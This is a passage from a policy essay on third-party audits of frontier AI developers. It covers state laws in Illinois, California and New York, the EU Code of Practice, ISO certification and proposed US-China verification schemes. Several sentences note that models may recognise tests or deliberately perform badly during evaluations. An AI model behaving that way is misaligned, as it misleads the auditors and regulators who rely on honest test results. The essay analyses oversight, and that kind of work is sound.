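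The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) had strong support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

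From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and follows it, among other duties. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as protecting model weights, responding to incidents and managing the risks of models used only inside the company. The framework requirement also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little past conduct to examine.

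Each developer defines its own danger thresholds and writes its own promises, so it has an incentive to word them vaguely. If Corvane's framework promises that no more than 40 employees can copy its model weights, an auditor who counts 61 has found a clear breach. If the framework promises only "appropriate limits on access", Corvane can argue that 61 is appropriate.

The law requires auditors to be competent and to have experience with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve the same client and has no auditor certificate to revoke. It also doesn't use any of the lotteries or repeat checks that researchers have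 proposed to stop auditor shopping.

Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make them read sensitive papers on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law does not expressly entitle them to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors as recipients of such reports. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers, an employee might want written protection before talking to an auditor.

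The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. METR had to negotiate for a similar right to tell readers what Anthropic had removed.

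The state also receives the redacted version. A regulator who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure would presumably need other legal powers to read the original text.

A bad report can lead to a fine only if the state attorney general sues, for example because the developer broke its own framework. Nobody else can bring a case under the law. A court could impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Refusing an audit carries the same maximum fines, so a company expecting a terrible report might prefer to refuse and pay. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent, but the refusal would also become public if the attorney general sued.

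### Disclosure laws and registered auditors

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for violations (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

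New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York, like Illinois, bars private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. Disclosure can still help lead to audits. If every large developer has to say whether outsiders tested its model, customers can see which models had no outside test.

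In September 2026 California passed two further laws, both aimed at auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for recognising "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January and requires these bodies to have suitable expertise, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, its sponsor. State officials will work with outside groups on the standards. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls and processes that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

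Illinois will therefore require audits but will not register the auditors. California will register auditors, though it will not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois developers could choose auditors from California's register, but the Illinois audits begin up to a year before that register has to exist.

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required annual audits of the largest models, because it set strict standards by model size without considering where companies used the models. Two years later he signed both auditor laws, but they require much less of developers, so his signature does not mean that he came to accept compulsory audits.

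### Proposals for a federal system

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how a state agency could license independent verification organisations. Licensing involves deciding who is fit to do the work, whereas registration can mean little more than listing an auditor's name. Virginia's lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

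Proposals for a federal licensing system had not become law by early December 2026. Congress has discussed wider AI legislation, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated 2 June, but a discussion draft only invites comments and has no legal force. OpenAI, which supported both of California's auditor laws, has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

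The Trump administration has preferred cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems, but the government kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Confidential reviews may find dangers, but they do little to create a norm because outsiders cannot tell which companies refused review or what reviewers asked of companies.

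A federal law might also replace the state rules. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law or standard instead of its own only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict. Congress could still override the state law with a weaker national standard, and developers would then be required to do less auditing.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Since August 2025 these developers have had to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and test them, though the Act lets developers do the testing themselves.

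The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks.

The Code lets a company skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe. The second is when the company starts looking early but cannot find qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Companies could use the second exception often because so few experienced evaluators are available.

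The outside test evaluates a model, so it may reveal little about how the company behaves. But the European Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. In Illinois and under the White House accord, by contrast, the developer appoints the auditors.

The AI Act's fines are also much larger than those in Illinois. Suppose Corvane has annual revenue of $10 billion. A first violation in Illinois could cost it up to $1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 percent, or $300 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, which could cost far more than either fine.

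Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, saying publicly that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that feels it must explain a refusal is acting as if a norm exists, but Meta objected to the whole Code, not to outside evaluation in particular. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor but is not legally binding, so its main objection to the Code may have been to the legal commitment.

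### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The 2026 accord followed an earlier set of AI promises to the White House. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration, and nine more joined later. Their promises included letting both insiders and outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour from their models, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what their models could and could not do. Five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord had made these commitments.

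*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

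The zeros account for most of that low figure. If 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing, the average for the other five was:

16 × 17% / 5 ≈ 54%

Companies that disclosed anything about protecting their weights scored about as well on this commitment as the whole group did across all eight commitments. The study does not show whether the other 11 companies had poor security or just said nothing about it. A careful company has good reasons not to describe its defences in public, so it could keep the commitment and still score zero.

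The scores could also be too generous. A company can publish an impressive security policy that its staff ignore, and someone who reads only public documents could not tell. Some promises were vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Another team could reasonably have chosen different criteria and found an average well above or below 52 percent.

Nor do the scores show what the promises achieved, since a company that already invited outside testers before July 2023 gets credit for continuing.

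An outside auditor could resolve some of this uncertainty by reading access records that a company rightly keeps private. The 2026 accord calls for such an auditor, unlike the 2023 commitments. But if the auditors report only to company boards, researchers scoring the new promises in 2028 will have to rely on the same kind of public documents that Wang and colleagues used.

### Should audits be compulsory?

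Voluntary schemes can start sooner than legal requirements. The accord gave companies about three months to hire an auditor. Illinois gave them 19 months from the final vote, and California has more than two years to set up its register. This comparison slightly overstates the accord's speed, because hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit. Companies can also revise a voluntary scheme in weeks if a test becomes useless, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a law.

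This flexibility matters while nobody agrees on what a good AI audit contains. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws because national and international standards were still developing and separate state rules could add to the confusion. Its members would also have to pay for audits, but the concern is reasonable. A law that prescribed today's tests might require auditors to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them.

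Companies may also cooperate more fully when they have chosen to be audited, since a reluctant company can limit what it hands over to what the law requires.

The case for compulsory audits is that voluntary schemes miss the companies that most need auditing. In the earlier example of 60 honest and 40 cheating AI companies, suppose companies can refuse a voluntary audit without consequences, and strict auditors catch 80 percent of the cheats they inspect. The cheats would avoid a voluntary scheme, whereas auditors in a compulsory scheme would inspect every company. But if the compulsory scheme let companies choose lenient auditors, who catch only 10 percent of cheats, all the cheats would choose them.

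| Scheme | Cheats caught | Share honest among companies with clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, strict auditors | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Compulsory, strict auditors | 32 of 40 | 88% |
| Compulsory, cheats choose lenient auditors | 4 of 40 | 62.5% |

The voluntary scheme works well for customers if every honest company volunteers, because customers can then avoid the 40 companies that don't. But it does nothing to protect people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack by an unaudited model. Protecting them requires inspecting the companies that cheat, and only the compulsory scheme with strict auditors does that well. The last row resembles Gujarat before the reform.

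The evidence therefore favours compulsory audits only when the law also controls how companies choose and pay their auditors. Illinois has made audits compulsory, but its law includes few such controls. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so their methods can change without a new law. Since no such standards yet exist for AI safety, the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what they are.

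Voluntary audits can also lead to compulsory ones, as they did in aviation, where ICAO gained some experience by auditing volunteers before it audited every member. AI companies' voluntary audits could provide similar experience before 2028, but they could also delay legislation if politicians agree with Sacks that the companies have already taken responsibility.

A binding law still applies only within the jurisdiction of the state that passes it. Illinois can fine a developer that does business there, but it has little power over a foreign developer that has no customers or offices in the state and lets anyone download its models. Audits remain voluntary for that developer unless its own government requires them.

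## International acceptance: shared standards and checks between rival states

No worldwide agreement requires countries to accept one another's AI audits. Friendly governments have begun to share testing methods and management standards so that people in one country can understand results from another. The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed on how to check what each other's companies do.

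### Shared methods for testing models

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to connect their government testers. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not include China.

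Members also test models together. In an exercise led by Singapore, they tested two openly downloadable models with over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones. An English-only audit could therefore give a Kenyan buyer false confidence. Another exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information.

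In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers existing capability tests that can be graded by software, often another AI model. It recommends that evaluators decide beforehand what they want to measure, score every model the same way, and record their settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

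One rule prevents a common error. Suppose an evaluator has 500 biology questions for Corvane's model, tries twenty ways of wording the instructions and reports the best score. Part of that score is luck. Under the guidance, the evaluator would adjust the wording on about 375 questions and report only the score on the other 125. If the model gets 70 percent of those right, the standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 125) ≈ 4 points

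All 500 questions would have given about 2 points. The evaluator accepts a less precise score to remove a bias in the model's favour.

The guidance leaves out much of what an AI audit needs: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and an explanation of how to interpret results. Two laboratories could follow it exactly and both report a score of 70 percent, and their governments could still disagree about whether a model with that score is safe to release. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

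### Certificates that cross borders

International standards for auditing a company's practices are more developed than the network's guidance on testing models. In December 2023 ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to assess risks, record decisions and correct mistakes. A private certification body can audit a company against the standard and certify it. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as what their auditors must know about AI.

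Suppose Corvane is based in Canada and wants to sell its model to a hospital in Japan. A Canadian certification body audits Corvane against ISO/IEC 42001. Canada's accreditation body has already confirmed that the certification body meets ISO/IEC 42006. Japan's accreditation body has examined Canada's and agreed to treat the Canadian body's decisions as equal to its own. The hospital can then rely on the certificate without knowing anything about the auditor.

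If 20 countries agreed in pairs to recognise one another's audits, they would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 separate agreements. A single joint arrangement would need only 20 signatures. Accreditation bodies already use arrangements of this kind but have yet to extend them fully to AI.

A joint arrangement also makes it easier to shop for an auditor abroad. If each of the 20 accreditation bodies has a 5 percent chance of being lax, the chance that at least one is lax is:

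1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A company that wants an easy audit needs to find only one.

Even close allies can take decades to trust each other's inspectors. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American regulators did not recognise the inspectors of every EU member until 2019. Under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates, but generally only up to the second of seven assurance levels. Under an AI auditing scheme, governments might similarly accept a foreign AAL-1 report but insist on their own auditors for deeper audits.

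An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a company's models are safe. The standard requires a process for assessing risks, but does not set a refusal rate or a limit on dangerous abilities. Corvane could follow its process, misjudge the danger and release a harmful model without losing its certificate. A company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, yet Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that the company had had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. A certificate is better evidence that someone at the company is responsible for fixing such problems than that its models are safe.

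Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen note in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that civil society has limited involvement in developing standards. Companies that help write a standard have an interest in one they can easily meet.

### China's tests, promises and proposals

China already requires some testing. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must assess their security and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The provider may do the testing itself or hire an outside body. Most of the risks on the standard's list concern content, such as politically forbidden statements and discrimination, so a foreign government would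 learn little from a good result about whether the model could help build a weapon.

Chinese organisations also work on more extreme risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, made voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. These commitments are as hard for outsiders to check as the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023. In February 2025, several Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes frontier safety research as newer in China than in the United States, but argues that both countries have experience worth sharing.

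Neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust the other's testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped organise the company commitments, belongs to a government ministry. The American testing institute is part of the Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that anything it showed the institute would help the department design further restrictions.

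China has meanwhile founded its own international organisation. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". This aim is a principle in Finnemore's sense because it gives nobody a specific duty. The organisation could later adopt rules on testing, and members might find it easier to accept rules they helped to write.

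China and the United States also negotiate directly. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed best practices for keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

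US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories must keep their lead. None of the measures announced so far would let either country inspect the other's companies.

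### What rivals could verify

The United States and China each worry that the other would take advantage of their caution. Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Neither side would accept the other's word, so researchers have designed ways for each to check compliance without having to trust the other's auditors.

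*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, assesses how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train a large model across many small data centres.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
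| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

By this assessment, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is feasible now. The pledge about military decisions is much harder to check, because an inspector would need to see how a weapon and its operators behave in secret operations.

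Harack and colleagues propose regulating data centres by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in them and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Before using the shared centre, each side would examine the centre's machines and software for hidden flaws. A government could then submit a confidential model or record of computing work. The machines would run an agreed check and release only the result, so rival experts would never see the model or record. But inspectors who see only a result cannot follow up on something odd, as a human auditor with access to staff and documents could.

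Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, divide the problem into two. States must check that the large-scale computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The pre-1991 nuclear inspectors in Iraq could do only the equivalent of checking what was declared. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification:

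| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total computing must match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; analysis needs trusted machines |
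| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The power-meter layer resembles nuclear material accounting, and has the same trouble with measurement error. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can perform:

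10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ training operations. If a computing cluster performs that many operations each month and inspectors can measure the total only to within 10 percent, its owner could hide 10²⁴ operations a month and reach the threshold in ten months. Inspectors would therefore need other checks too, such as repeating part of the declared work to see whether it produces the same model.

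Baker and colleagues think the layers could reinforce one another because they are largely independent. Their independence is less convincing for the layers that depend on staff. Suppose a whistleblower programme and interviews each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that both miss it is 25 percent. But if a government entrusts the secret project only to loyal officials, the loyalty that stops them from reporting a violation also leads them to hide it in interviews, and the chance that both layers miss it is closer to 50 percent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are also among the few layers that states could set up without inventing anything.

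A developer could submit one model for testing and release another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore treats proving that an evaluation is authentic as a separate goal, alongside locating AI chips and ruling out large training runs. Even an authentic test may give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested or deliberately performs badly. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on computing, does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

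The chip and data-centre schemes would take years to build, while Amodei feared a major disaster within 6 to 12 months. Governments could shorten the delay by testing verification methods before they reach an agreement. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured one of the other side's nuclear tests. A treaty limiting the size of such tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

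American and Chinese AI researchers have already studied verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), which also had European authors, compared three approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It concluded that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

### A club of willing states

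The easiest route to acceptance is for governments that already trust one another to recognise each other's auditors. The ten members of the measurement network could start with a shared standard for low-level audits and add deeper ones later. Companies would have a reason to support this, because one audit that ten governments accept is cheaper than ten separate audits. The members could also proceed without a rival's consent.

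The main objection is that the club would leave out China, which Finnemore and Sikkink would probably call a critical state. If the expectation applied only to club members, two sets of auditors could emerge, each trusted only by its own side, much like the rival election observers from the OSCE and the Commonwealth of Independent States. If China's new organisation someday certifies models, a buyer in a country outside both groups might not know which certificate to trust.

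### Market access

A large market could instead refuse products that lack a recognised audit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would certify whole countries on how well they oversee AI, much as aviation auditors assess governments. Other countries would then restrict trade in AI products from uncertified countries. This approach has a precedent, since market pressure opened Chinese audit files to American inspectors.

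Trade restrictions work only on developers that need access to the market. A developer that releases its model for free download may have no sales to lose. Poor countries without the staff to pass an assessment could also lose access to trade, even if their AI companies were careful.

Advanced chips might be a stronger incentive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower limits. China would then gain chips by accepting checks. But Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it was already allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. If so, access to American chips may already be losing some of its value as a bargaining tool.

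### A treaty body

Only a treaty could bind rival states to the same rules and give inspectors a right to look for undeclared work. With an international inspectorate, no government would have to trust its rival's auditors, and the inspectorate could keep working after the leaders who created it left office. Of the three routes, a treaty best addresses the danger that a model built in one country causes a disaster in another.

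It is also the route the current American government most clearly rejects. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had earlier found that China and the United States disagreed about the role the United Nations should play.

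Even willing governments might agree to restrict only what they can easily check. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could similarly cover large, visible data centres and omit the secret military projects that worry governments most.

### Acting before an agreement

Wallach and colleagues argue that governance should not wait for a treaty. Of the five components in their proposed international system, only a body with powers to enforce standards would need a treaty. Certification tools, research and an international observatory could start sooner. They note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when governments adopted it, but prepared the way for later treaties. The Carnegie Endowment likewise favours "AI safety in parallel", in which the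 United States and China each strengthen their own safety work and share selected information about threats and testing. Amodei, who wants global coordination eventually, wrote that his three steps need not happen strictly in order.

The usual objection to a country acting alone, that it will fall behind, is much weaker against audits than against a pause. The objection to a pause is serious because it would set a developer back by months, whereas audits take staff time and may delay a release by a few weeks. An audit could still lead to a longer delay, but only if the auditor found something that the developer's own government would probably want to know about.

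National auditing systems could become hard to combine if each country's auditors measured different things. China and the United States could limit this problem without inspecting anything secret. Their institutes could each test the same openly downloadable model, exchange full test records and work out why their results differed.
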